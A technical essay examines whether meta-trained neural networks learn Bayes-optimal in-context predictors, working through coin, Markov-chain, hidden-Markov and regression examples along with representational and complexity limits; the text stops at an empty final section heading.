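# Do gradient-trained networks find Bayes-optimal in-context predictors?

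## The Bayes-optimal predictor and why training aims at it

A neural network learns in context when it adapts to a task from examples in its input while its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed. Given a few worked examples in the prompt, large language models can often treat a new item in the same way. Much smaller networks also learn in context after meta-training, which means training one network on many sequences, each from a freshly drawn task. In these small settings, the researcher chooses the tasks and can often calculate the best possible forecast exactly.

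A network that minimises its average prediction error over randomly drawn tasks must predict the way a Bayesian statistician would if they knew how the tasks were drawn. Nearly all neural networks are trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights. Whether it finds such a predictor depends on the task and the network.

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the training loop. Each round clears the network's memory, draws a task at random, generates one or more sequences from that task, and changes the weights slightly to reduce the prediction error on those sequences. The task prior is the distribution from which the loop draws its tasks. The network receives only the data that the task produced, never the task's identity.

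### One coin and two priors

Let each task be a coin with bias θ, its probability of landing heads, and each sequence a series of flips of that coin. The network reads the flips so far and outputs a probability that the next one is heads. Suppose it has read three heads and one tail.

Four flips are little evidence about a coin's bias, so the best forecast depends on how common each bias is as well as on the sample frequency of 3/4. Under a uniform prior, every bias θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior, the probability of each bias given the flips. It multiplies the prior probability of each bias by θ³(1 − θ), the probability that such a coin produces these flips in this order, and rescales the results so that they total one. The forecast is the average bias under the posterior. For a uniform prior, this is (heads + 1)/(flips + 2), which here is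 4/6, or 0.667.

Now suppose there are only two kinds of coin, with biases 0.2 and 0.8, in equal numbers. A coin with bias 0.8 produces these four flips with probability 0.1024, and a coin with bias 0.2 produces them with probability 0.0064. The odds are therefore 16 to 1 that the coin has bias 0.8, and the best forecast is (16/17) × 0.8 + (1/17) × 0.2 = 0.765. Changing the mix of coins has moved the best forecast by about 0.1, even though the flips are the same.

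Both numbers are instances of the posterior predictive, the forecast of the next observation averaged over all tasks, each weighted by its probability given the data so far. Write c for the context (the observations so far) and x for the next observation:

B(x | c) = Σ P(θ | c) · P(x | θ, c), summed over all tasks θ.

If the tasks form a continuous range, an integral replaces the sum. The Bayes predictor is the one that outputs B for the task prior used in training.

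### What the training loss measures

Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to the actual outcome. It is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A forecast of 0.667 for heads has a loss of 0.585 bits if the coin lands heads and 1.585 bits if it lands tails. Training reduces the average of this loss. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) worked out which predictor minimizes that average in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, a DeepMind report from which the later theory takes its argument.

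Suppose there are 60,000 training sequences, each from a new coin with a uniformly drawn bias. About 3,000 of them open with heads, heads, heads, tails. These come from many different coins, most of which favour heads, and about 2,000 of them continue with another head. That proportion, 2/3, is the posterior predictive probability of heads, although no network has been trained and nobody has applied Bayes' rule. Coins that rarely produce this opening contribute few of the sequences that have it, so the sampling already weights each coin by how likely it is to produce the opening. Ortega and colleagues describe the training samples as implicitly filtered by Bayes' rule.

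It follows that after a context c the next observation is x with probability B(x | c), as far as anyone can tell who sees only the sequence. A predictor Q that gives x the probability Q(x | c) therefore has, at this context, an average log loss of

−Σ B(x | c) log₂ Q(x | c), summed over the possible observations x.

Adding and subtracting log₂ B(x | c) inside the sum splits it in two:

−Σ B(x | c) log₂ B(x | c) + Σ B(x | c) log₂ [B(x | c) / Q(x | c)].

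The first part is the average loss of the Bayes predictor itself, and Q does not occur in it. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from B to Q, written D(B ‖ Q), a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Averaging over contexts, in the proportions in which the prior produces them, gives the central identity:

expected log loss of Q = expected log loss of B + expected D(B ‖ Q).

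A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. So no predictor that sees the same data does better than the Bayes predictor on average, and any predictor that does equally well must give the same forecasts in every context that can occur. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (Genewein, Delétang and colleagues, 2023) gives the identity for whole sequences. *Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) gives it for one observation at a time, which allows a comparison at each position in the sequence.

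The coin shows how large these penalties are. Suppose a network outputs 0.70 after three heads and one tail, under the uniform prior, where the Bayes predictor outputs 0.667. The divergence is

(2/3) log₂(0.6667/0.70) + (1/3) log₂(0.3333/0.30) = −0.04693 + 0.05067 = 0.0037 bits.

The average loss at this context rises from 0.9183 bits to 0.9220. Since the context occurs in only one in twenty sequences, the average loss on the fifth flip rises by less than 0.0002 bits. Small errors near the optimum add little to the loss, and even less in rare contexts, so training puts little pressure on the network to remove them. The identity also implies that errors in contexts the prior never produces add nothing to the loss.

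Using the wrong prior increases the loss more. If the coins have only biases 0.2 and 0.8, forecasting 0.667 from a uniform prior instead of 0.765 adds 0.033 bits of expected loss at the same context, and these losses add up over a sequence. Feder and Urbanke compared the two Bayesian predictors on coins with these two biases and found that the one with the two-point prior lost 2.290 bits less over 256 predictions. "Bayesian" is therefore too loose a description of the target, because an exact Bayesian calculation from some other prior still predicts less well than the Bayes predictor for the tasks at hand.

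Many experiments use regression in place of coins. The task is then a function f, the context consists of pairs of an input and a noisy value of f, and the network outputs a single number, its estimate of f at a new input. The usual loss is squared error, and the best output is the posterior mean, the average of f at the new input over all functions, weighted by their posterior probability. Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, give the matching identity for any predictor M with bounded outputs:

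expected squared error of M = expected (M − posterior mean)² + expected posterior variance.

Here the error is the distance to the noise-free value of f. The identity holds because a random variable's mean squared distance from a fixed number equals its variance plus the squared distance from that number to its mean. If the network in the coin example had to estimate the bias itself, an output of 0.70 would add 0.0011 to a posterior variance of 0.0317. The variance term is the same for every predictor, and only a longer context reduces it.

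### Regret and the gap to Bayes

The divergence term in the log-loss identity is the gap to Bayes, which is a network's expected log loss minus that of the Bayes predictor on the same sequences. Many papers instead plot regret, the expected extra loss compared with a predictor that knows the true task. Regret is a much stricter measure, because even the Bayes predictor has some regret when it must infer the task from a few observations.

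After three heads and one tail under the uniform prior, a predictor that knew the coin's bias would still lose 0.8095 bits on average on the next flip, because the flip is random. The Bayes predictor loses 0.9183 bits, so its regret is 0.1088 bits. A network that outputs 0.70 loses 0.9220 bits and has a regret of 0.1125 bits, about 97 per cent of which comes from not knowing the coin's bias. The network is only 0.0037 bits worse than the Bayes predictor, though its regret alone might make it look poor. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) divides a sequence model's total loss the same way, into the entropy of the source, the regret of the ideal Bayesian predictor and the remaining approximation gap.

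The Bayes predictor's regret per observation shrinks as the context grows. Its expected total regret over a sequence of any length is at most log₂(1/w), where w is the prior probability of the true task. With two equally likely coins, w is 1/2, so the bound is one bit. Under the uniform prior, no single bias has positive probability, so this bound does not apply, and the total grows without limit, but only with the logarithm of the sequence length.

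The gap to Bayes cannot be negative on average over tasks drawn from the prior, but it can be negative on a single task, as Feder and Urbanke point out. If the coin in the example has bias 0.8, the network's prediction of 0.70 is closer to the truth than the Bayes predictor's 0.667, and the network's regret on the next flip is 0.037 bits, against 0.063 for the Bayes predictor. If the coin is fair, the network's regret is 0.126 bits against 0.085. A network that beats the Bayes predictor on a few hand-picked tasks therefore doesn't contradict the theory, because when tasks are weighted by prior probability, it must lose at least as much on the other tasks as it gains on these.

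### From the optimum to a trained network

So far nothing has been said about gradient descent, or indeed about neural networks. The identity locates the minimum of the loss. To conclude that a trained network sits there, one needs an argument with five premises:

1. Every training sequence comes from a task drawn afresh from one fixed prior, and the network receives the sequence without the identity of the task.
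2. Training minimises the right loss: log loss for forecasts in the form of probabilities, squared error where the target is the posterior mean.
3. Some setting of the network's weights gives the Bayes predictor, exactly or closely (realisability).
4. Training arrives at such a setting (convergence).
5. The training sequences are numerous enough for the average loss over them to stand in for the expected loss.

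If all five hold, the network's outputs approximate the posterior predictive on sequences that are common under the prior. The weights do not change while the network reads a new sequence, so it adapts only through its internal activity. Ortega and colleagues call this an amortised Bayesian update, meaning that the work of inference is done once, during training, and the trained network only has to evaluate a function.

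Their theory assumes that the network can represent the minimiser, that a large number of sequences are sampled, and that training attains the minimum. Later in the report they call the last of these "a very strong assumption". Genewein, Delétang and colleagues singled out realisability and convergence as the two conditions a trained network has to meet. They thought it "far from clear" that networks with memory meet them, so they tested several architectures on binary sequences whose statistics change without warning.

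Some of these premises are more doubtful than others. With simulated data, an experimenter can guarantee fresh tasks, choose the loss, and usually generate as many sequences as the computing budget allows. Departures from the first two premises change the predictor that training aims at. Under absolute error, the best output is the posterior median rather than the mean. If a training set repeats a limited list of tasks, that list is its effective prior. Feder and Urbanke observe that when the data are not fresh draws from a stable family of sources, there is no Bayes predictor of this kind for a network to learn. Realisability and convergence affect only whether a particular network reaches the optimal predictor, not which predictor is optimal.

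### Three sources of error

A network whose gap is above zero has fallen short on representation, on data or on optimisation, possibly on all of them at once. Learning theory has a standard way of keeping the account, due to Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*. Applied to meta-training, it compares the expected loss of four predictors: the Bayes predictor; the best-in-class predictor, meaning the best that the given architecture can represent; the predictor within that architecture that has the lowest loss on the actual training set; and the one that the training algorithm returns. Each step along this list contributes one term:

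gap to Bayes = representation error + finite-data error + optimisation error.

Bottou and Bousquet call the first two approximation error and estimation error. A larger architecture generally lowers the representation error and raises the finite-data error, because a more flexible network can fit chance patterns in the training set. Only the optimisation error can be negative, because a run that stops early may have a higher training loss than the exact minimiser and still do better on new sequences. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* attributes the distance between a network and the exact Bayesian mixture to the same three causes and leaves practical bounds on it to future research.

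The split is useful for reading theorems. Wakayama and Suzuki bound the gap, in squared error, for a simplified transformer that averages features over the examples in its context. (A transformer is the architecture behind current language models; it normally weights the items in its context unequally.) Let m be the number of features, N the number of training sequences and p their length. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the bound is

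m^(−2α/d) + m/(pN) + 1/N,

where d is the dimension of one example and α measures how smoothly the Bayes predictor varies with its inputs. The first term is representation error and the other two are finite-data error. No term for optimisation appears, because the theorem concerns the exact minimiser of the training loss. "Provably Bayesian", in the title of their paper, thus describes a network that has already solved the optimisation problem, and the theorem leaves open whether gradient descent solves it.

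One also cannot read the three errors, or even the gap from the Bayesian loss, off a loss curve alone. For example, after three heads and one tail, an average loss of 0.92 bits is close to optimal under the uniform prior but poor under the prior with biases 0.2 and 0.8, where the Bayes predictor's loss is 0.787 bits. Computing the gap requires the exact Bayesian loss, which is why so much of the experimental work uses coins, Markov chains and linear regression.

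Even then, the subtraction gives only the total excess loss, without separating its causes. Two networks could both level off 0.01 bits above the Bayes predictor. One has too few layers for the calculation and has found the best weights it can. The other could represent the Bayes predictor exactly, but gradient descent has settled on different weights. Their loss curves may look identical, but a better optimiser would help only the second network.

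Telling such cases apart takes other evidence. If we can specify weights that make the architecture compute the Bayes predictor, the representation error is zero, whatever training does. If every training step uses newly generated sequences, there is no fixed training set to overfit, and too little data means too few training steps. A gap that shrinks as the network grows does not by itself show that the smaller network had representation error, because a larger network may be easier to train as well as able to represent more.

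## What networks can represent, and at what size

General theorems guarantee that some network can represent almost any continuous predictor, but that network may be astronomically large. The networks constructed explicitly for coin flips, Markov chains and regression are far smaller. For some other priors, there is reason to doubt that any network of feasible size can represent the Bayes predictor, and for one famous prior, no algorithm can compute it.

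### Universal approximation theorems

The classical theorem, which George Cybenko, Kurt Hornik and others proved in several versions from 1989 onwards, concerns networks with one hidden layer. These compute W₂ · act(W₁x + h₁) + h₂, where x is the input vector, W₁, W₂, h₁ and h₂ are weights, and act is a fixed nonlinear function applied to each coordinate separately. Kang, Lee and Cheng (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context*, use the following version. If act is not a polynomial and ψ is a continuous function on a compact (closed and bounded) set of inputs, then for every δ > 0, a network with some width and some choice of weights has output within δ of ψ(x) at every x in the set.

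The theorem puts no limit on the width, assumes exact real arithmetic and gives no method of finding the weights. It also fixes the input dimension, so each context length may need its own network. For coin flips the guarantee is close to trivial, because there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 sequences of 20 flips and a wide enough network can store a forecast for each. Under a uniform prior, a separate forecast for each sequence is unnecessary, since the forecast after 20 flips depends only on the number of heads, which has 21 possible values.

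A transformer processes a sequence of vectors, one for each position. In an attention layer, each attention head gives every position a weighted average of vectors from the sequence, with weights that depend on scores comparing that position with each of the others. A layer may have several heads. Feed-forward layers then transform each position's vector separately, using the same parameters at every position. Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2019), in *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?*, proved that transformers can approximate arbitrary functions of a sequence, which is not obvious given how much the positions share parameters.

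Let f be a continuous function that maps n vectors of dimension d to n vectors of dimension d, on a compact domain. For every ε > 0 and every p from 1 up to but not including infinity, there is a transformer g with

(∫ ‖f(X) − g(X)‖ₚᵖ dX)^(1/p) ≤ ε.

Two heads of size 1 in each attention layer and four hidden units in each feed-forward layer are enough, whatever n and d are. The transformer needs trainable position encodings, which are vectors added to the input to mark each item's position. Without them, the theorem covers only functions for which permuting the inputs permutes the outputs in the same way. Such functions are enough for predicting coin flips, whose order is irrelevant, but not for predicting a Markov chain.

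The network is large only in depth. The proof cuts the domain into small cubes of side δ, uses attention to give each cube its own code, and uses feed-forward layers to look up the output for each code. This takes on the order of n(1/δ)^(dn) layers. With ten scalar inputs and δ = 0.1, that is about 10¹¹ layers. If reordering the inputs reorders the target's outputs in the same way, the number of layers falls by a factor of 10! to about 28,000. Yun and colleagues show that the exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case for targets assumed only to be continuous.

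The theorem also fixes the sequence length in advance and, like the classical one, assumes unlimited precision. Its error is an average over the domain, weighted by volume. The gap to Bayes instead weights contexts by their probability under the task prior, so a network could satisfy the theorem's bound and still predict badly in a small region that has high probability under the prior.

A more recent theorem is about in-context learning itself. Li, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Meet In-Context Learning*, consider a whole class of functions on the unit ball and ask for one transformer that can predict any of them from n noisy examples in its input. Their main assumption limits how strongly the functions oscillate. Write each f as a sum of waves, with F_f(ω) the amplitude at frequency ω. The class has a Barron parameter

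sup |f(0)| + ∫ ‖ω‖ sup |F_f(ω)| dω,

where both suprema run over all functions in the class, and this parameter must be finite. For linear functions a·x + b it is at most the largest allowed ‖a‖ plus the largest allowed |b|.

Under this assumption there is a transformer with L layers, a bounded number of heads per layer and vectors of dimension d + 2q + 7 whose squared error is at most of the order

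1/√n + q/L + (log M)/q,

if one leaves out logarithmic factors and treats the Barron parameter and the noise level as constants. Here q is the number of features that the network computes from each input, and M is a covering number, the number of grid points needed to come close to every pair of a function and an input. The bound holds for every function in the class, except on a set of contexts whose probability shrinks like n⁻¹⁰. Halving the target error takes about twice as many features, four times as many layers and four times as many examples.

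Li and colleagues first prove that every function in the class is nearly a weighted sum of the same q features, with a bound on the total size of the weights. They then build layers that estimate those weights from the examples by the Lasso, a form of least squares with a penalty on the total size of the weights. Each step of the Lasso algorithm takes two layers. The attention in the construction applies a logistic function to each score instead of the usual softmax, which makes the attention weights positive and rescales them to sum to one.

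No task prior appears in this theorem because the error is the distance to the true function. Averaged over any prior on the class, that error includes the posterior variance as well as the gap to Bayes. The bound guarantees a small gap to Bayes when n is large, but little for short contexts. In linear regression of fixed dimension, the posterior variance falls roughly as 1/n, much faster than 1/√n, so even with unlimited depth a predictor could satisfy the bound and still be far worse than the Bayes predictor. Li and colleagues name tighter dependence on n and L as future work and leave the dynamics of training open.

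### Memory

All of these theorems assume that the network receives the context. Genewein and colleagues proved in 2023 that greater expressive power cannot make up for missing context. They call a predictor memoryless if its forecast for step t may depend on t but not on earlier observations. Suppose the prior includes two sources whose average forecasts for some series of symbols do not converge to each other over time. Then no memoryless predictor's forecasts converge to those of the Bayesian mixture on every source in the prior.

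A memoryless predictor can do worse than the Bayes predictor even with only two coins. Suppose each sequence comes from one of two equally common coins, with biases 0.2 and 0.8. The Bayes predictor soon identifies the coin, and its forecast approaches that coin's bias. A memoryless predictor must output the same number for both coins at any given step, so its forecast is off by at least 0.3 for at least one of them. The best it can do is always output 0.5, which gives a loss of 1 bit per flip, while the Bayes predictor's loss approaches 0.722 bits per flip.

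Genewein and colleagues extend the argument to stationary predictors that use only the last k observations. If k is 4, the coin with bias 0.2 still produces four heads in a row at 0.16 per cent of positions, however long the sequence is. The Bayes predictor ignores such a run once it has hundreds of earlier flips, but a predictor limited to four flips treats it as strong evidence for the other coin. The error becomes rarer as k grows but never vanishes. A transformer whose context window is shorter than the sequence has the same limitation.

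### A coin predictor in one layer

For the coin with a uniform prior, one can write down the weights. Place a start token, a fixed symbol, before the first flip. One attention head gives every flip the same score and the start token a very low one, so it averages the flips, with heads as 1 and tails as 0, and returns the fraction of heads f. A second head gives the same score to the start token and all n flips, and passes on a 1 from the start token and a 0 from each flip. Its output is 1/(n + 1), which the feed-forward layer can convert to 1/n. That layer then computes

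(f + 1/n)/(1 + 2/n).

If f is the fraction of heads in n flips, the output (f + 1/n)/(1 + 2/n) equals (heads + 1)/(n + 2), the exact posterior predictive. After three heads and one tail, f is 0.75 and 1/n is 0.25, so the output is 1/1.5 ≈ 0.667.

f is undefined for an empty context. Including the start token in both averages fixes this. With g = heads/(n + 1) and a = 1/(n + 1), the forecast is (g + a)/(1 + a), which is correctly 1/2 before the first flip.

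A feed-forward layer only approximates division, but the function here is smooth and its inputs always lie between 0 and 1, so one layer of moderate width works for sequences of every length. Changing f or 1/n changes the formula's output by at most the same amount, so errors in either do not grow. Arithmetic with about log₂ n bits therefore keeps the forecast accurate to about 1/n.

Under log loss, a small error matters more when the forecast is close to zero. After 98 tails and no heads, the exact forecast for heads is 0.01. A network that is wrong by 0.01 may output 0, and its loss is then infinite if the coin lands heads. A bound on the error in the probabilities therefore does not by itself limit how far the network's log loss is above the Bayes-optimal loss.

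The prior determines how hard it is for the feed-forward layer to approximate the Bayes-optimal forecast. If the coin's bias is 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability, each head multiplies the odds on 0.8 by 4 and each tail divides them by 4, so the forecast depends on the difference between heads and tails. After 1,000 flips, the forecast is 0.765 with 501 heads and 0.235 with 499, although the fraction of heads, f, differs by only 0.002. The forecast's slope in f near 1/2 grows in proportion to n, so no fixed feed-forward layer with inputs f and 1/n can approximate it accurately at every length. These errors barely affect the expected loss, because coins with these biases almost never produce near-equal counts in 1,000 flips.

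### Markov chains and hidden states

In a Markov chain of order k, the probabilities for the next symbol depend on the last k symbols. Suppose the prior draws a separate set of probabilities for each possible history of k symbols, uniformly over all distributions. Bondaschi, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), in *From Markov to Laplace*, recall that the Bayes predictor is then the coin formula again, restricted to the places where the current history occurred before. For two symbols it is

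(n_j + 1)/(n + 2),

where n now counts the earlier occurrences of the history and n_j those that symbol j followed. In the sequence A B A A B A B A, the current symbol A has occurred four times before, and B followed it three times. For a chain of order one the forecast for B is 4/6, or 0.667.

A transformer can find these places in two layers. In the first, each position copies the symbol before it. In the second, the last position gives a high score to every position whose copied symbol equals the current one, and averages the symbols at those positions. Interpretability researchers call this arrangement an induction head. If a start token receives the same score as a match, the number of matches can be computed from its weight a, and the formula (g + a)/(1 + a) turns the average g into the exact forecast. Softmax attention never gives a non-matching position a weight of exactly zero, so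 matches must score well above non-matches. In a sequence of 1,000 symbols, a score gap of about 14 keeps the combined weight of all non-matches below one thousandth of the weight of a single match.

Longer histories need either more heads or more layers. Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers on Markov Data*, give three constructions for a chain of order k over S symbols:

| Layers | Heads per layer | Vector dimension | How the network collects the last k symbols |
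|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | k in the first | (k + 2)S + k + 1 | One head looks up each of the k positions |
| About log₂ k | 1 | At most 2k(S + 1) + S | Each layer doubles the stretch of sequence that a position covers |
| 3 | 1 | Proportional to S | One head adds up the symbols with weights 1, 2, 4 and so on |

The three-layer construction relies on each number having only one binary expansion. If the last three symbols are A, B, A, then A gets weight 1 + 4 = 5 and B gets weight 2, and no other sequence of three symbols gives the pair (5, 2). Layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales vectors, then gives all such codes the same length, so the score between two positions is highest exactly when their histories match. For an error of order 1/T in a sequence of length T, the construction requires about log₂ T + k bits per weight, up to a constant factor.

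These networks compute the maximum-likelihood estimate n_j/n, without adding one to each count. Rajaraman and colleagues note that the Bayes predictor is the smoothed version. The difference is small after many matches, but the plain ratio gives probability zero to any symbol that has not yet followed the current history, and it is undefined when the history is new. To reach the Bayes predictor's log loss, a network must add the smoothing, for instance through the start token.

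They also prove a lower bound on the size of a one-layer transformer. Suppose it has H heads, vectors of dimension D and p bits of precision. If it computes the plain ratio for third-order chains over three symbols to within 1/(3T), then 2pH + Dp + 2 ≥ T/3. At 16 bits and T = 100,000, 2H + D must be at least 2,083, and this requirement grows in proportion to the length T. Adding a second layer removes the requirement. Their other lower bounds are conditional. If every layer before the last attends by position alone and the network has no layer normalisation, a two-layer transformer needs at least k − 2 heads to match histories of length k.

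Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, replaces attention with a state of fixed size. At each step it multiplies the state by a factor between 0 and 1 and adds a term that depends on recent inputs. Bondaschi and colleagues show that one such layer can represent the Bayes predictor for any first-order chain with a finite number S of symbols. A short convolution, a weighted sum over the last few inputs, lets the layer register which symbol has just followed which. With the decay factor close to 1, the state works as a table of counts, from which the layer reads the row for the current symbol. When they trained Mamba on chains of order k, it succeeded only if the convolution covered at least k + 1 inputs. A recurrent network needs a larger state as the order rises, because any of the S^k possible histories might come up next and an exact predictor must carry counts for all of them. A transformer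 keeps the sequence, so it can count again when a history comes up.

In a hidden Markov model the network sees only noisy signs of an underlying state. If the model itself is known, the Bayes predictor tracks a belief vector b, the probability of each hidden state given the observations so far. Hu, Liu and Jin (2024), in *On Limitation of Transformer for Learning HMMs*, write the update after an observation o as

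new b = M_o b, rescaled so that its entries total one,

where the matrix M_o combines the probabilities of moving between states with the probability that each state emits o. A recurrent network can make this update once per observation. A transformer can take a shortcut, because matrix products may be grouped in any way: it can multiply neighbouring matrices in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, and so combine eight observations in three rounds. Hu and colleagues prove that an L-layer transformer of finite precision can fit any hidden Markov model on sequences of length at least 2^L. Twelve layers thus reach 4,096 observations.

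If the states and noise are Gaussian and the dynamics are linear, the belief update is the Kalman filter, which is a linear recurrence. *Bayesian Optimality of In-Context Learning with Selective State Spaces* (Zhang and Xing, 2026) sketches a proof that a Mamba-like layer can reproduce this filter for a system with known parameters. With a prior over unknown systems, the network must represent more, because the Bayes predictor averages over many filters, weighting each by how well it has predicted so far.

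### Regression by repeated correction

In Bayesian linear regression, each task is a weight vector w, and each example pairs an input xᵢ with yᵢ = w·xᵢ plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². If the prior on w is Gaussian with mean zero and variance τ² in every direction, the posterior mean is the ridge regression estimate. This is the w that minimises

Σ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + λ‖w‖², with λ = σ²/τ².

Gradient descent reaches it by repeating the step

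w ← w + η[Σ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)xᵢ − λw],

in which η is the step size. The sum runs over the examples in the context, and each term is an input multiplied by the current prediction error on it. Attention computes sums of this form, so a transformer with fixed weights can carry out the steps one after another as data pass through its layers. The quantity that changes is an estimate of w held in the activations.

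*Transformers as Statisticians* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) constructs transformers with L + 1 layers that approximate L steps of gradient descent for ridge regression and many other convex problems. Errors from individual layers add up only linearly in L, so later layers do not magnify earlier errors. The transformers' attention layers use a rectified linear function instead of softmax.

The number of steps the network needs depends on the inputs. Let κ be the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of XᵀX + λI, where the rows of X are the inputs. With a standard step size, each step multiplies the error by at most 1 − 1/κ, so 10 steps are enough to reduce the error a thousandfold if κ is 2, and 66 are enough if κ is 10. In general, depth of order κ log(1/ε) is enough for accuracy ε.

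If the noise level also varies between tasks, no single ridge estimate is optimal. The Bayes predictor averages the estimates for the possible noise levels, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Bai and colleagues build a transformer that approximates this average by fitting several ridge estimates to one part of the context, testing them on the rest and using the one that predicts best. They prove that the result is nearly Bayes-optimal.

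All of this yields a posterior mean. Kang and colleagues construct a network that outputs the entire posterior predictive distribution for Gaussian-process regression. A Gaussian process is a prior over functions under which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian; a kernel K(x, x′) gives their covariances. After n examples with noise variance σ², the next observation at x has a normal distribution with

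mean = kᵀ(G + σ²I)⁻¹Y and variance = K(x, x) + σ² − kᵀ(G + σ²I)⁻¹k.

Here Y lists the observed values, G contains the kernel between all pairs of observed inputs, and k the kernel between each of them and x. Both expressions contain kᵀ(G + σ²I)⁻¹v, with v = Y for the mean and v = k for the variance. The network obtains both by running the same iteration twice in parallel, one step per layer:

u(x) ← u(x) + η[Σ K(xᵢ, x)(vᵢ − u(xᵢ)) − σ²u(x)].

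Take a single example with value y, a query at the same input, a kernel value of 1 and σ² = 0.25. The exact posterior mean is y/1.25 = 0.8y. Starting from zero with η = 0.5, the iteration gives 0.5y, 0.688y, 0.758y and 0.784y, and each layer leaves 37.5 per cent of the previous error. A feed-forward layer then converts the mean and variance into probabilities for a set of bins, which together cover the plausible range of outcomes. Kang and colleagues bound the total variation distance between this output and the true posterior predictive (the largest difference between the probabilities that the two assign to any event) by a constant times

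e^(−(1−ρ)L) + δ + 1/(number of bins) + probability outside the range,

where ρ is the share of the error that survives each layer and δ the error of the feed-forward approximation.

However, ρ depends on the context. Suppose the same input occurs four times. The sum in the update then has four terms, and with η = 0.5 each layer multiplies the error by 1 − 0.5 × 4.25 = −1.125, so the iteration diverges. In general, the largest safe step size shrinks like 1/n, and weights that suit short contexts fail on long ones. Kang and colleagues show that normalised attention, in which the weights on the examples sum to one, largely solves this. It divides the step by the sum of the kernel values, so in this example each layer multiplies the error by 0.469.

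Normalisation keeps the iteration stable but not fast. For the widely used radial basis function kernel, which decreases smoothly with distance, their theorem uses depth of order n log(1/ε), so doubling the context length doubles the number of layers. This depth is sufficient for one deliberately simple design with a single step size, and they caution against reading it as a law for trained networks. They also state that the existence of these weights does not imply that ordinary training finds them.

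### What fixed depth rules out

The constructions for hidden Markov models and Gaussian processes grow deeper as the context grows longer. Complexity theory suggests that some of this growth is unavoidable. TC⁰ is the class of problems solvable by circuits with a constant number of layers and a polynomial number of gates, which may take a majority vote over any number of inputs. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proves that a transformer of fixed depth can solve only problems in this class if its numerical precision grows no faster than the logarithm of the sequence length. The circuits are also uniform, meaning that a simple procedure generates the circuit for each length. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to precision far higher than any used in practice.

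Membership in TC⁰ is a proved limit on what these networks can compute, but for many priors it doesn't rule out exact forecasts. Counting, multiplication and division are all in TC⁰, and so are the exact forecasts for coins and for Markov chains of fixed order.

Keeping track of a hidden state can be harder. Suppose a source starts with five cards in a row, emits a sequence of observations that each name a rearrangement of the cards, and then reveals which card is on the left. A Bayes predictor that knows the rules forecasts that card with certainty, so it must compose all the rearrangements. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that composing permutations of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹, the class of problems solvable by logarithmic-depth circuits with two-input gates. Complexity theorists conjecture that NC¹ is larger than TC⁰. If they are right, no transformer of fixed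 depth and logarithmic precision can predict this source correctly for sequences of every length.

Even then, the limit is asymptotic. Hu and colleagues show that 20 layers can cover about a million observations of a hidden Markov model. The limit also applies to a single pass through the network for each forecast. A network that writes intermediate results into its own input performs more steps in sequence. Hu and colleagues use a training method of this kind to let shallow transformers handle longer sequences.

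### Predictors that are too costly to compute

A network may be limited by its total computation as well as its depth. A posterior predictive may have a one-line formula and still require more arithmetic than any computer can perform.

Suppose each task is a hidden set of positions in a string of d bits. Each example has a random string and a label, which is 1 if the string has an odd number of ones at the hidden positions and 0 otherwise. Noise then flips each label with probability 0.1. Under the prior, all 2^d sets are equally likely. The posterior probability of a set is proportional to 0.9^r × 0.1^w, where r is the number of labels the set predicts correctly and w is the number it predicts incorrectly. The Bayes predictor weights each set's prediction by this probability and sums over all sets. A network could check all 1,024 sets when d = 10, but when d = 100 there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰,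 too many to check individually.

Each label carries at most 0.531 bits of information about the set, so identifying its 100 unknown bits takes at least 188 examples, though not many more are needed. Once the set is identified, the Bayes predictor gives each new label a probability near 0.9 or 0.1. Its expected loss is about 0.469 bits per label, compared with 1 bit for a network that always outputs 0.5.

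If a network of moderate size came within 0.05 bits of the Bayes predictor at this point, anyone could use it to find the hidden set. A forecast on the wrong side of 0.5 has an expected loss at least 0.531 bits higher than that of the Bayes forecast, so the network could be on the wrong side for at most about 9 per cent of new strings. To test whether a position belongs to the set, one takes a random string, flips the bit at that position, and compares the network's forecasts for the two strings. The true label changes if and only if the position belongs to the set, and a majority vote over many random strings gives the right answer on most contexts. One can check the resulting set against further examples and, if it fails, start again with a new context.

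This procedure would solve learning parity with noise, a problem that cryptographers conjecture has no polynomial-time algorithm. Some encryption and authentication schemes depend on this conjecture. If it also holds for algorithms that come with precomputed numbers, such as network weights, then no network of size polynomial in d comes close to the Bayes predictor on these tasks, however it is trained. Parities also cause a separate difficulty for gradient descent, which arises even when a small network could represent the answer. The argument requires noisy labels, because Gaussian elimination recovers the set from noise-free labels in polynomial time.

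The theorem of Li and colleagues does not avoid this problem. Writing each parity as a product of cosines extends it to a smooth function, and the resulting class satisfies the theorem's assumption. But different parities are made of waves at different frequencies, and the Barron parameter takes the largest amplitude across the class at each frequency, then adds these amplitudes together. The parameter therefore grows at least as fast as 2^d, and so does the depth of the network in the theorem.

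A more basic limit applies to Solomonoff's predictor, which provably no algorithm can compute. Its prior covers every source that a computer program can generate, and a program's weight halves with each additional bit of length. Computing the posterior predictive requires knowing which programs will print another symbol and which will run forever without doing so, and no algorithm can decide that in general. Running more programs for longer makes the estimates approach the right values, but one can never know how far off they still are. A network with computable weights is itself an algorithm, so it cannot match this predictor on sequences of every length. Up to any fixed length, the predictions form a finite table, and by the classical approximation theorem some network reproduces it, though no general procedure could fill in the table's entries.

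## Cases where convergence has been proved

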